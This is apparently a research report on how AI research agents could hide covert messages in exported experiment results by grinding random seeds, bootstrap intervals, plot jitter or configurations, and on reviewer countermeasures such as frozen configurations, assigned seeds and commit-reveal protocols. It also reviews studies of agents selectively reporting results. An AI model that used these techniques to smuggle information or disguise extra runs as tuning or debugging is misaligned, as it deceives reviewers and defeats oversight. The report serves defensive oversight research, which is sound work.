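If the artifact contains eight accuracy figures from eight experiments, each with its own seed, the agent can put 4 bits into each figure. It searches for the first until it matches, keeps it, and moves on to the second. The total is 8 × 16 = 128 runs, or about 21 hours. In general, k bits spread over l separately seeded results cost

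l × 2^(k/l)

runs on average. The table shows the cost of 32 bits for different values of l. The results in the first three rows would have to be more detailed than a single accuracy figure, which can't hold 8 bits or more.

| Separately seeded results | Bits in each | Average number of runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 82,000 years |
| 2 | 16 | 131,072 | 2.5 years |
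| 4 | 8 | 1,024 | 7 days |
| 8 | 4 | 128 | 21 hours |
| 16 | 2 | 64 | 11 hours |
| 32 | 1 | 64 | 11 hours |

The agent saves so many runs because it can keep each partial success. Similarly, a thief can open a combination lock in fewer tries if it clicks at each correct digit than if he must guess the whole combination at once. The counting argument of Dedić and colleagues shows that no other way of dividing the work would reduce the number of runs much further. For example, with eight results and 48 runs in total, the agent could send at most 9% of all 32-bit messages.

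Splitting also makes the search harder to notice in computing records. An honest agent needs eight runs for eight results, so 128 runs are 16 times as many as needed. For 32 results, an honest agent needs 32 runs, and grinding only doubles that to 64. An agent might explain the extra 32 runs as debugging or crashed jobs.

The obvious countermeasure is to use one seed for the whole batch. A fixed rule then derives each experiment's seed from the batch seed, for example by hashing the batch seed with the experiment's number. The agent can no longer change one result and keep the other seven, so if it dislikes any of them, it has to rerun all eight, and each attempt takes 80 minutes.

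In a day of computing, an agent with eight separate seeds can try 18 runs for each result, which gives it about 4.2 bits per result and 33 bits in all. With a single seed for the whole batch, the same 144 runs allow only 18 attempts at the batch, so the agent gets about 4.2 bits in total. A larger batch adds no bits per attempt, and each attempt takes more computing. The rule also has to cover reruns after crashes, because an agent that can rerun one failed experiment with a new seed can again search over that result separately.

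### The cheapest random stage

So far each attempt has required a training run, but an exported result often depends on other random steps, and the agent will search over whichever takes the least compute. Suppose the agent adds a 95% bootstrap interval to its accuracy figure, based on 1,000 resamplings of the 10,000 test results.

Changing the bootstrap seed typically moves each end of the interval by about 0.02 points, or two images. Each endpoint therefore has an entropy of about 3 bits, and the two together have about 6, nearly as much as the accuracy itself. If one bootstrap takes a tenth of a second, the agent can find a 6-bit match in about 6 seconds, whereas finding one by retraining would take nearly 11 hours.

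Plot jitter can take even less computation to search and can carry far more bits. In a scatter plot saved as a file of coordinates, the receiver can read the exact displacement of every point. Suppose the seed has 64 bits and a program can compute the first few displacements for a million seeds per second. It would find a seed that matches a 32-bit message in about 72 minutes on average. The same search would take about 80,000 years if each attempt required a ten-minute training run.

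An assigned training seed therefore achieves little if the agent still chooses the seed for the error bars or the plot. The reviewer has to find every random step that affects the exported artifact, including those that plotting and statistics software runs by default. Some of these steps are easy to remove from the agent's control. A standard formula gives an error bar for an accuracy without random numbers, and the reviewer can add the plot's jitter after the data have left the environment.

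An agent that chooses the training seed can search over jitter without retraining, even if the seeds for all remaining random steps are derived from the training seed. It can calculate the jitter for millions of training seeds in advance and train only with the one it likes. The same shortcut works on a batch seed when one experiment in the batch is very quick. The agent runs the quick experiment with many batch seeds, picks a seed whose result encodes the message, and runs the slow experiments once with that seed.

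The rules can prevent such previews by making each later seed depend on the result of the slow stage, for instance by hashing the trained model's answers. Every attempt then requires a full training run again. But if a rerun's answers differ even slightly, as can happen on GPUs, it will produce a different seed and therefore different jitter. A master seed assigned from outside avoids this problem, because the agent has no other seeds to preview. This works only if the agent can't change the configuration after learning the seed, since each version of the code or data would give it another result to choose from.

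## Ordinary seed selection, and what a reviewer can detect

A reviewer who learns that an agent ran an experiment 16 times and exported one result will want to know about the other 15. The agent can plausibly answer that it was choosing a seed, since researchers often try several and pick one. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) recommends that practitioners tune the seed just as they tune the learning rate. He objects to other habits, such as fixing a single seed and calling the result replicable, and he found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing.

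An agent searching for a seed that carries a message can therefore claim it was tuning. A reviewer can tell the difference only if the two kinds of search leave different traces.

### Seed hacking

Picking the best of several trained models is reasonable if someone is going to use that model. It becomes seed hacking when a researcher presents the selected score as evidence that a method works better than other methods. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) simulates how often this practice would produce a false discovery in differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data.

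They fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 500 random seeds. To simulate cheating, they drew ten of those runs and reported the best three as a new method. The baseline was three runs drawn at random from the same 500, so any difference between the two "methods" came from selection or luck. They repeated this 1,000 times for ordinary training and for each of four levels of privacy.

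Under one common rule, the method with the better average wins if the gap between the two averages exceeds the sum of their standard deviations. The imaginary method won by this rule 345 times out of 1,000 in ordinary training and 402 times at the strongest privacy level. It still won 141 and 191 times under a stricter paired t-test, where Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 wins without seed hacking. These rates are high even though the standard deviation across ordinary runs was only 0.02 percentage points. A small spread doesn't protect against selection because both tests compare the gap with the spread between runs.

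In private training, researchers also can't excuse a chosen seed as ordinary seed selection. The seed determines the noise that protects privacy, and Bao and Bindschaedler point out that choosing it by a criterion an attacker could replicate breaks the privacy guarantee.

### How far results move with the seed

In the best-known measurement, which is older, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds (*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*). Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely regard a difference of 1.82 points, the gap between his lowest and highest results, as significant. When he trained for twice as long with 500 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.20 points, the same as in the hypothetical ten-minute experiment. His short runs took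 30 seconds each, so all 10,000 took about 83 hours on one GPU. At that speed, an agent could try seeds until the accuracy figure encoded a 4-bit message, which would take 8 minutes on average.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data changed the results most, while the initial weights generally contributed less than half as much variance. The total variation was about as large as the improvements that papers in those fields were reporting. A reviewer who controls the seed for the initial weights but lets the agent choose the data split therefore leaves the agent in control of the larger source of variation.

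Language models also vary with the seed, often by more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and found a standard deviation of over 4 points on one language-understanding task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed was roughly twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark.

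Even after a model is trained, its score depends on the random numbers used to generate its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at software problems. Scores based on a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which switches off random word choice.

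A score with a wider spread in percentage points doesn't necessarily carry more bits. One of the mathematics benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a standard deviation of 15 points is 4.5 questions, and the score holds about 4 bits. Picard's standard deviation of 0.23 points is 23 images out of 10,000, so that score holds about 6.6 bits. But an agent may be able to search seeds faster on the mathematics benchmark, because generating 30 answers can be much quicker than training a model.

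Less is known about large training runs because few people can afford to repeat them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that measuring seed noise directly is too expensive at that scale, so it estimates the noise from the last checkpoints of a single run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs but repeats one important comparison at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the large gains on two other benchmarks appeared with every seed.

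### Research agents that report selectively

The evidence suggests that many AI agents don't report everything they run, so an unexplained search may not stand out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system scores its candidate experiments internally and selects one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates ranked from best to worst, then reversed the candidates' test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. A sound procedure would ignore the change, since using test scores to choose what to report inflates the reported performance. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst-ranked candidate before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory the share rose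 from 1% to 10%.

Newer agents do similar things when the instructions invite it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analysis fixed in advance. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case study closer to seed hacking, called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all.

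Agents don't always report results selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the model calls and code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate. Undisclosed extra runs are still common enough to have an ordinary explanation, which makes them hard for a reviewer to interpret.

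### The best result and the matching result

Seed hacking and grinding can use the same runs and differ only in the rule for when to stop and which run to choose. The table compares them in the ten-minute experiment.

| | One honest run | Best of 16 runs | Grinding for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exported accuracy | 94.00% | 94.35% | about 94.00% |
| Average of reruns with fresh seeds | 94.00% | 94.00% | 94.00% |
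| Rerun with the reported seed, on an ideal machine | same figure | same figure | same figure |
| Average computing time | 10 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Retraining with fresh seeds exposes a hacked result because the result falls back towards the average. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) shows this pattern. Agents searched for good settings for a physics simulation, and one setting's error was lower in the original search than in any of ten later retrainings. The original run would rank first among the eleven about 9% of the time by luck alone, so this case is only suggestive. Evidence from several cases adds up quickly. If ten comparable experiments each reported the best of 16 runs, their results would average 0.35 points too high, while the average of ten honest results would rarely be off by more than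 0.13.

Grinding with a secret codebook produces no such shift, so a comparison with fresh seeds misses it.

A more elaborate test would also miss an agent that selects by codebook. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an agent on subsamples of its data and estimate how much more often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. In one of their applications, an agent that explicitly tried to restrain its search still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Their method can correct the reported p-value for this. An agent that selects by codebook has no preference for favourable results, so the ratio would be about 1 and there would be nothing to correct.

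### What the results and seeds reveal

A reviewer can detect seed hacking from the exported values, given enough fresh runs for comparison. The values can also reveal careless grinding, for instance when the codebook never changes and the message repeats. Reading the accompanying report more closely adds little. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with different assigned personas reached diverging and often opposite conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts.

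Many researchers use familiar numbers as seeds. *DAGent* (2026), for example, reports training runs with seeds 42, 123 and 777. A seed like 2817364051 is worth asking about because it could carry a 32-bit message. It may still have an innocent origin, since Prabhu and colleagues found that some machine-learning software sets its seed from the system time.

A familiar seed can't carry a long message, but an agent could still have tried 0, 1 and 123 before reporting 42. It could also keep 42 throughout and make trivial changes to the configuration. Picard observed that researchers who keep adjusting their models unintentionally carry out an "implicit scan of seeds", because even changes that don't matter produce new random outcomes. An agent could do this deliberately. Requiring 42 at least isn't known to reduce accuracy, since *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found no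 support for the belief that 42 beats other seeds.

### What logs and computing records reveal

Run logs show results that the agent chose not to export. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored 119 existing agent runs from their logs alone. In one set, where agents tried to speed up language model training, only 16% of the experiments that an agent judged to be improvements had beaten the best result so far.

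Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an AI auditor detect selective reporting. With only the paper, the auditor caught 32% of projects with selective reporting. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67%, and it wrongly flagged 27% of clean projects. If one project in twenty had the problem, only about one in nine flagged projects would actually have it. Luo and colleagues also warn that their method may fail against adversarial misuse or anything that never appears in a log.

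The last warning matters most here, because an agent that writes its own log can leave runs out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a typical research pipeline doesn't record discarded comparisons. The environment therefore has to write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it.

Checking where each number came from is useful but doesn't detect seed grinding. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four fifths of the unsupported numbers in a sample of agent-written papers existed in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files let through 87–95% of these errors, so they built a checker that also tests whether the number's context matches the claim. A result obtained by grinding seeds would pass either check, because the number does come from the run the agent names.

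A complete log lets the reviewer test an agent's claim that it was tuning the seed. If it was, the exported result should be the best of its runs. If the agent was instead rerunning until a result carried its hidden message, and this took 16 runs, that result would also be the best only about one time in sixteen. When the exported result is middling, the tuning claim is inconsistent with the log, though the agent could say instead that the earlier runs were for debugging.

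Records of computing time don't depend on what the agent says. Suppose an agent lists 12 ten-minute runs, which should take 2 hours, but the machine's meter shows 5. The extra 3 hours are enough for 18 more runs. The reviewer can check how long a run normally takes by repeating one. This check works best for long training runs, where even one extra attempt is noticeable. It works poorly for Picard's 30-second runs and hardly at all for bootstrap intervals and plot jitter, where thousands of attempts can fit within ordinary overhead.

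### Counting runs, and the need for many of them

A reviewer has to detect grinding by counting attempts, because a grinding agent exports a genuine result with a genuine seed. Unlike an honest agent, it has looked at other results it could have exported. N attempts allow about log₂ N bits, so the reviewer can also use the count to estimate the message's maximum length without knowing how it is encoded.

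The amount an agent can send depends on the number of possible exports, which can be much larger than the number of runs. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a cheater who made ten runs and could average any three of them, which gives 120 possible averages. A grinding agent with the same freedom could send up to 6.9 bits if it reported the average precisely enough to distinguish them all. It could send only 3.3 bits by choosing a single run from the ten.

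However, honest work often needs many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade on a coding task takes about 21 runs of each model, and that telling the tested agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend several independent runs per task. A reviewer who treated every large number of runs as evidence of a hidden message would mostly accuse careful researchers, and a strict cap on runs would make the results less reliable.

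The solution is to remove the agent's choice among runs without limiting how many it makes. The agent can make 113 runs if it exports all 113 results, or a statistic that it fixed before the first run, most obviously the average over all of them. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses a different statistic in a system that designs rewards for reinforcement learning. The system trains up to ten seeds and shows its evaluator the run closest to the median, so that an unusually good or bad run doesn't mislead the evaluator. The same rule would suit an exported figure, because it selects one run without letting the agent choose which.

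The rule has to cover every choice that could carry a message. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the seed values, the number of samples, the policy on retries and the criteria for excluding runs among the choices that researchers can bend after seeing results. A covert sender could use any of them too. If an agent makes 20 runs and may drop any four as outliers, it can typically move the average to about a dozen different values at two decimal places, which is enough to encode more than 3 bits. Even if the agent has to export every result, the reviewer should sort the rows, because 16 different results can appear in about 21 trillion orders, enough to encode 44 bits.

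A reviewer still needs the computing record, because an agent could make 160 runs and present 16 of them as the complete set. If the metered compute matches the exported runs, the agent could have discarded few training runs, although it could still have searched over seeds for the random steps that take less compute.

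## Seeds fixed in advance

The simplest way to stop an agent from choosing among seeds is to fix the seed before the experiment starts. A lab can adopt a convention, such as seed 0 for a single run and seeds 0 to 4 for an average over five, or the reviewer can assign the agent a seed or list of seeds for each experiment. Under either rule, a printed seed can't carry a message because the agent didn't pick it. Each configuration also has only one permitted result, so N falls to 1.

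Fixing seeds in advance works only if the agent can't adapt anything else to the seed. The result also depends on the configuration, which the agent usually writes.

### Trying configurations instead of seeds

Suppose the agent in the ten-minute experiment has to use seed 0. It can still vary the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so it trains at 0.100000, then 0.100001, then 0.100002. These changes make the classifier no better or worse on average, but small numerical differences tend to grow over thousands of training steps, so each run usually ends with a different accuracy. The agent is deliberately doing what Picard calls an "implicit scan of seeds". A 4-bit message still takes about 16 runs, as it did when the agent could change the seed.

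The log now lists 16 runs with one seed and 16 learning rates, which looks like ordinary tuning, so fixing the seed can make the search look more legitimate than it did when the seed could vary.

The agent could change many things besides the learning rate. There are 1.25 billion ways to swap two rows in a training file of 50,000 rows. With a fixed seed, the shuffle moves the same positions every time, so a reordered file produces different training batches, and a different test set if the shuffle also splits the data. Many programs also contain small constants that people rarely examine, such as the number added to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A change in the sixth digit might not affect the accuracy of a short, stable training run, but the agent would notice this and make a larger change.

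A setting can also carry a message directly, as a printed seed can. If the agent publishes a learning rate of 0.100372 and chose the last three digits freely, those digits carry about 10 bits, and the agent needed only one run to send them. The reviewer can prevent this by requiring round numbers for settings.

### Deriving the seed from the configuration

One possible fix is to compute the seed by hashing the configuration. Then nobody has to assign seeds, anyone can recompute the correct one, and the agent can't choose the seed for a given configuration.

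But the agent can still change the configuration, and every change produces a new seed. In one respect this is worse than always using seed 0, where rewording a comment in the code has no effect on the run. If the hash covers the whole file, rewording a comment gives the agent a new seed. Leaving comments out of the hash doesn't help much, because the learning rate has to stay in, and the agent can change its sixth digit instead. Hashing is also fast, so the agent can still preview the shuffles and plot jitter that each seed produces before it trains.

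Cryptographers have faced this problem in standards for elliptic curves, which are equations that many encryption systems use to agree on secret keys. A standard gives everyone the same curve. If its writers secretly knew how to break a small fraction of curves, they could search for one of those and publish it. To allay suspicion that it had done this, the US standards agency NIST computed a coefficient of each curve's equation by hashing a seed, and published the seed with the curve.

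Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, showed that this proves little. They searched for curves with a coefficient that began with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, as a stand-in for a secret weakness. This happens about once in 4.3 billion tries. By trying seeds on a cluster of 41 GPUs, they found a suitable 256-bit curve within 7 hours. In this report's terms, they embedded a 32-bit message in the curve by grinding seeds.

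The group, which calls itself the BADA55 Research Team, objects to calling such curves "verifiably random". Checking a curve verifies a hash computation, and the check would succeed even if the seed involved no randomness. The same is true of a training seed that matches the hash of its configuration.

### "Nothing up my sleeve" numbers

A reviewer might respond by demanding a good reason for every choice. Cryptographers try to meet that demand with "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, constants such as π or e that nobody could have invented for a hidden purpose. Brainpool, a German consortium that distrusted NIST's unexplained seeds, took the seeds for its own curves from the digits of e.

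Bernstein and colleagues imitated this procedure and counted the innocent-looking choices it left open. They tried the following options.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Mathematical constant, such as π, e, √2 or cos(1) | 17 |
| The constant or its reciprocal | almost 2 |
| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round or truncate | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that steps through candidates | 9 |
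| Length of the input to the hash function | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to derive one coefficient's seed from the other's | 8 |

None of these numbers is large, but they multiply to nearly 900,000. Bernstein and colleagues put the total at roughly 2²⁰, or about a million procedures, and their cluster tried them all in a few hours. This time they wanted the digits BADA55 to appear anywhere in one coefficient, which has a probability of about 1 in 136,000. Several procedures gave such a curve. They published one of these procedures, which started from cos(1), with a plausible reason for every step.

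Johannes Merkle, a co-author of Brainpool's specification, objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice when π and e are far more prominent. According to the BADA55 Research Team's *New VPR curves* (2015), the team then produced a second curve that started from e and also contained BADA55. Rejecting cos(1) had achieved little because so many other choices remained.

The demonstration was about 3 bits weaker than its publicity. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, pointed out that the group claimed to allow a one-in-a-million weakness but had shown a property of about 1 in 2¹⁷. The chance of finding a property of probability p among N independent curves follows the same formula as the search over seeds. It is about Np when Np is small, as *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) explains. With a million curves, a one-in-a-million property turns up about 63% of the time.

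Stricter rules for choosing a curve left fewer options, but always more than one. Some researchers propose dropping the hash function and taking the smallest coefficient that passes the security tests. Bernstein and colleagues counted 294,912 defensible ways to define "smallest" and the tests, enough to encode 18 bits. Requiring the fastest secure curve cut the number to fewer than 960, still enough to encode almost 10 bits. They knew of no proposal that would leave exactly one curve.

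These counts rest on the researchers' judgment of what the public would accept, which they inferred from constants that had drawn no complaints, not from a survey. They also report that people who see a single finished procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others were possible. A reviewer who reads one finished configuration faces the same difficulty.

Machine learning experiments can easily reach similar numbers. If an experiment has ten settings and each has four defensible values, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, defensible configurations. Limiting settings to round, well-justified values therefore doesn't keep N small. An agent would need 20 years to try every configuration at 10 minutes per run, so in practice its computing time limits a search over training runs, but not a search over plot jitter.

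### Freezing the configuration before assigning the seed

The agent can search over configurations because it knows the seed, or can calculate it, before it settles on a configuration. The remedy is to make the agent settle on a configuration before it can know or calculate the seed.

1. The agent develops its experiment with any seeds it likes, and none of these results leave the environment.
2. It submits a complete configuration, including the data in their final order, the stopping rule, and the code for the analysis and plots.
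3. The reviewer stores a copy, gives it a number and only then draws a seed.
4. The experiment runs with that seed, and the reviewer records the result under the same number.

A commitment can prove to outsiders that the freeze came before the seed, and a public randomness beacon can supply the seed.

Under this rule, the reviewer doesn't have to limit how many development runs the agent does. Careful work needs these runs, and they don't reveal the exact accuracy that a fresh seed will give. Only frozen configurations count towards N.

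The seed has to be unpredictable, however. If the agent knows that the reviewer always assigns seed 0, it can try configurations with that seed until one gives an accuracy that encodes its message, and then freeze that configuration. Always assigning the same seed therefore fails even if the agent can't change anything after the freeze.

A short list of possible seeds is not much better. Suppose the reviewer draws a seed from 0 to 9 and the agent wants to send one bit. The agent can test 16 configurations on all ten seeds in 160 runs, or about 27 hours. There is a 59% chance that at least one configuration gives the right bit for eight or more of the ten seeds. If one does and the agent freezes it, the receiver will get the right bit at least 80% of the time. With billions of possible seeds, the agent can test only a tiny fraction of them.

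The reviewer also has to count the frozen configurations. After a disappointing result, an agent may say it has found a bug and submit a corrected version, which gets a new seed and is therefore another attempt. Honest researchers also find bugs late, so a ban on resubmission would force them to export results they know are wrong. It is better to number the submissions and release all the results, or at least to state that the exported figure came from, say, the third of three submissions.

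When an experiment needs repeated runs, the reviewer can assign 20 seeds to one frozen configuration, require the average of all 20 runs, and count them together as one attempt.

Fixing the seeds in advance doesn't stop an agent from hiding a message in the design of the experiment. The agent could deliberately train for fewer steps, so that accuracy averages 93% instead of 94%. These averages differ by five standard deviations, so the receiver could tell them apart with almost any seed. The reviewer can catch the message only by asking why the agent chose such a short training run.

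### Making the program use the assigned seed

An assigned seed has no effect unless the program uses it. A program can accept the assigned seed and then reseed the generator with a number the agent tried in rehearsal. The log still shows the assigned seed, but the agent picked the result from its rehearsals.

Code can also take random numbers from the operating system or the clock. Nobody can then reproduce the run exactly, and an agent with an excuse to restart it gets different random numbers under the same seed.

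A frozen program can even contain the whole search. It could derive 16 further seeds from the assigned one, train 16 models and print the result that matches the message. The reviewer's list would show one configuration and one seed, although N was 16. Such a program would have to contain the message and the codebook in some form, which a careful reader might find. It would also take 16 times as long as training one model, so a limit on computing time per run is a useful second check.

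Code written in good faith can also fail to use the assigned seed, because machine-learning software has many separate sources of randomness. A reviewer who sets the seed in one library may not control the randomness in another. Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries. PyTorch uses different generators on ordinary processors and GPUs, so the same seed gives different numbers on each. JAX requires the user to supply every seed. Keras uses the text "global_seed" by default, and one type of privacy noise in TensorFlow Privacy takes its seed from the system time. FedML-AI, a library for training across many computers, doesn't let users set the seed at all.

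Prabhu and colleagues also built a tool, RNGGuard, that controls random functions while a program runs. It first analyses a library's source code to find the basic random functions and everything that depends on them. When the program starts, RNGGuard replaces those functions in memory with its own versions, which Python allows without changing the library's files. In its static mode, it supplies a safely seeded generator wherever the program has not specified one, and it switches privacy noise to a cryptographically secure generator. In its dynamic mode, it also runs statistical tests on the numbers and warns when they don't follow the expected distribution.

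In one trial, Prabhu and colleagues tampered with the function that sets a network's initial weights so that it drew them from a flat distribution instead of a bell curve. RNGGuard detected the change both because the function called the wrong basic random function and because its output failed the statistical test.

The static mode's slowdown is tolerable. It made individual random functions 46–112% slower and lengthened one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds, compared with 132 seconds in the dynamic mode. In a separate benchmark with privacy noise, a pass took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds with full testing. Running the tests alongside training and checking only every tenth sequence reduced the time to 108 seconds.

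RNGGuard does not currently enforce an assigned seed. It protects well-meaning developers from unsafe randomness, so it takes fresh seeds from the operating system, which makes a run impossible to repeat. A reviewer could adapt it to supply generators derived from the assigned seed. But RNGGuard makes its replacements inside the Python program, and a hostile agent that writes the program could probably undo them or call compiled code that RNGGuard doesn't cover. RNGGuard also has to load before the libraries it protects. Prabhu and colleagues tested it only on PyTorch and on FedML-AI, which uses PyTorch's random functions.

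Statistical tests can't show how a seed was chosen, because they check only the numbers that the generator produces. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that the digits of π, e and √2 pass standard randomness tests. A good generator passes them too, whether the reviewer assigned its seed or the agent picked it after a long search.

The reviewer has to control randomness from outside the agent's code. They can launch the frozen program in an environment that blocks the operating system's random source, provides an artificial clock and sets every library's seed from the assigned one. A program could still evade these controls by reseeding itself with a constant. To check for this, the reviewer can run the program with a second seed. If the result stays exactly the same, the program is probably ignoring its seed. Rerunning the program with the original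 seed can expose other hidden sources of randomness, although GPU nondeterminism makes the results harder to compare.

### Differential privacy needs a secret seed

Publishing the assigned seed is normally good practice because it lets others repeat the run, but in differentially private training it destroys the privacy protection.

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two datasets, D₀ and D₁, that differ in one person's record. A randomized training program F is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

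Pr[F(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D₁) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In Bao and Bindschaedler's definition, the probabilities come from the randomness in F.

For someone who knows the seed, F is deterministic, so each dataset gives one fixed output. If the two outputs differ, let S contain only the output from D₀. The inequality then becomes 1 ≤ δ, which is false for any useful δ. The noise is still in the model, but an attacker who can compute it can subtract it.

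Privacy noise can be reconstructed even when its seed is secret, if the seed has few enough possible values. Prabhu and colleagues describe this weakness in TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model on data held by many participants. The software derives the seed for some of its privacy noise from the server's clock, measured in microseconds. A participant who can guess the server's start time to within 10 seconds has only 10 million seeds to try, or about 23 bits. The participant can test them offline, reconstruct the noise for every round and recover the training updates it masks. An unpublished 32-bit seed has only about 430 times as many possibilities, so an assigned seed for privacy noise should be much longer than 32 bits.

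Selecting the seed also breaks the privacy guarantee, and private training gives an agent a wider range of results to select from. In one of Bao and Bindschaedler's comparisons over 500 seeds, accuracy had a spread of 5.57 points with privacy noise and 3.61 points without it. If the whole distribution widened in that proportion, each accuracy figure would carry about 0.6 more bits of information.

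An audit of the finished program may not reveal an unsafe generator. Prabhu and colleagues ran an auditing tool called DeltaSiege on Opacus, PyTorch's library for private training, ten times at each of six privacy levels. They found roughly as many violations with a cryptographically secure generator as with an ordinary one. Opacus uses the ordinary generator by default because it is faster, but its developers recommend the secure one for final training.

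The reviewer can combine privacy with assigned seeds by splitting the randomness. A published seed can control the initial weights and the image transformations. A trusted program outside the agent's control should use a long secret seed to generate the privacy noise and select the training batches, since the privacy guarantee depends on both. The agent can't choose the secret seed, see it or request another, so N stays at 1. Outsiders can't repeat the run exactly, but the reviewer can keep the secret seed in protected storage and repeat the run for them.

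## Commit-reveal protocols and the problem of aborted runs

A reader outside the lab has to trust a reviewer who says they drew a seed only after the agent froze its configuration. The reviewer might have tried 16 seeds and kept the best result, or the agent might have known the seed a day early. A commit-reveal protocol lets outsiders check the order of events. Like every other rule for assigning seeds, though, it still gives an agent another attempt if the agent gets a new seed after a run crashes.

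### Hiding and binding

A commitment works like a number in a locked box. Its author hands over the box now and the key later. It has two properties:

- Hiding: nobody can learn the value until the author reveals it.
- Binding: the author can't reveal a different value from the one they committed to.

A cryptographic hash function H provides both properties in practice. To commit to a random number r, the author publishes H(r), then later publishes r so that anyone can recompute the hash. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. It is hiding only if r is hard to guess. If r were a 32-bit seed, a program computing a million hashes per second could try every value in 72 minutes, so r should have about 256 random bits.

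Commit-reveal protocols go back to *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981). Alice and Bob have divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If Alice tosses the coin and Bob guesses the result, she can tell him he lost whatever the coin shows. In Blum's simplest version, Alice picks a number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks that it gives the f(x) he received. The result is heads if he guessed right.

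Blum worried that f(x) might give away whether x was even, so he also designed a version in which Bob multiplies two 80-digit primes and sends Alice the product n. She picks x and sends back the remainder when x² is divided by n. This remainder has square roots of two types, in equal numbers, and Bob guesses which type Alice picked. He can do no better than chance, because both types fit what he received equally well. Alice can't switch to a root of the other type without factoring n, which Blum assumed would take a thousand 1980 supercomputers more than five years. Hiding is therefore absolute, but binding depends on limits to Alice's computing power. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, as *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) cites a proof that two parties with unlimited computing power can't jointly produce an unbiased coin.

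Blum recommended coin flipping for any protocol in which an adversary must pick random bits but would gain by picking them non-randomly. An agent that chooses its own seed is in this position.

### A protocol for experiments

The protocol needs an assigner, a person or program that supplies the randomness. This may be the reviewer.

1. The assigner picks a random 256-bit number r and publishes H(r).
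2. The agent freezes its configuration, gives the reviewer a copy and commits to it with d, a hash of the whole configuration.
3. The assigner reveals r, and anyone can check it against the published hash.
4. The seed for run number i is H(r, d, i).
5. The reviewer runs the frozen configuration with that seed.

The assigner must reveal r only after the freeze. Otherwise, the agent can compute the seed for any configuration and keep changing the configuration until the result encodes its message.

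If the assigner picks r after seeing the configuration, the assigner can search for a favorable value. A lab that wanted a good headline figure could try 16 values of r and publish the best result. Publishing H(r) at the start prevents this.

The hash d has to cover the entire configuration, or the agent can change any part left out once it knows the seed. Every frozen configuration also needs its own r, because an agent that already knows r can search for a second configuration that suits it.

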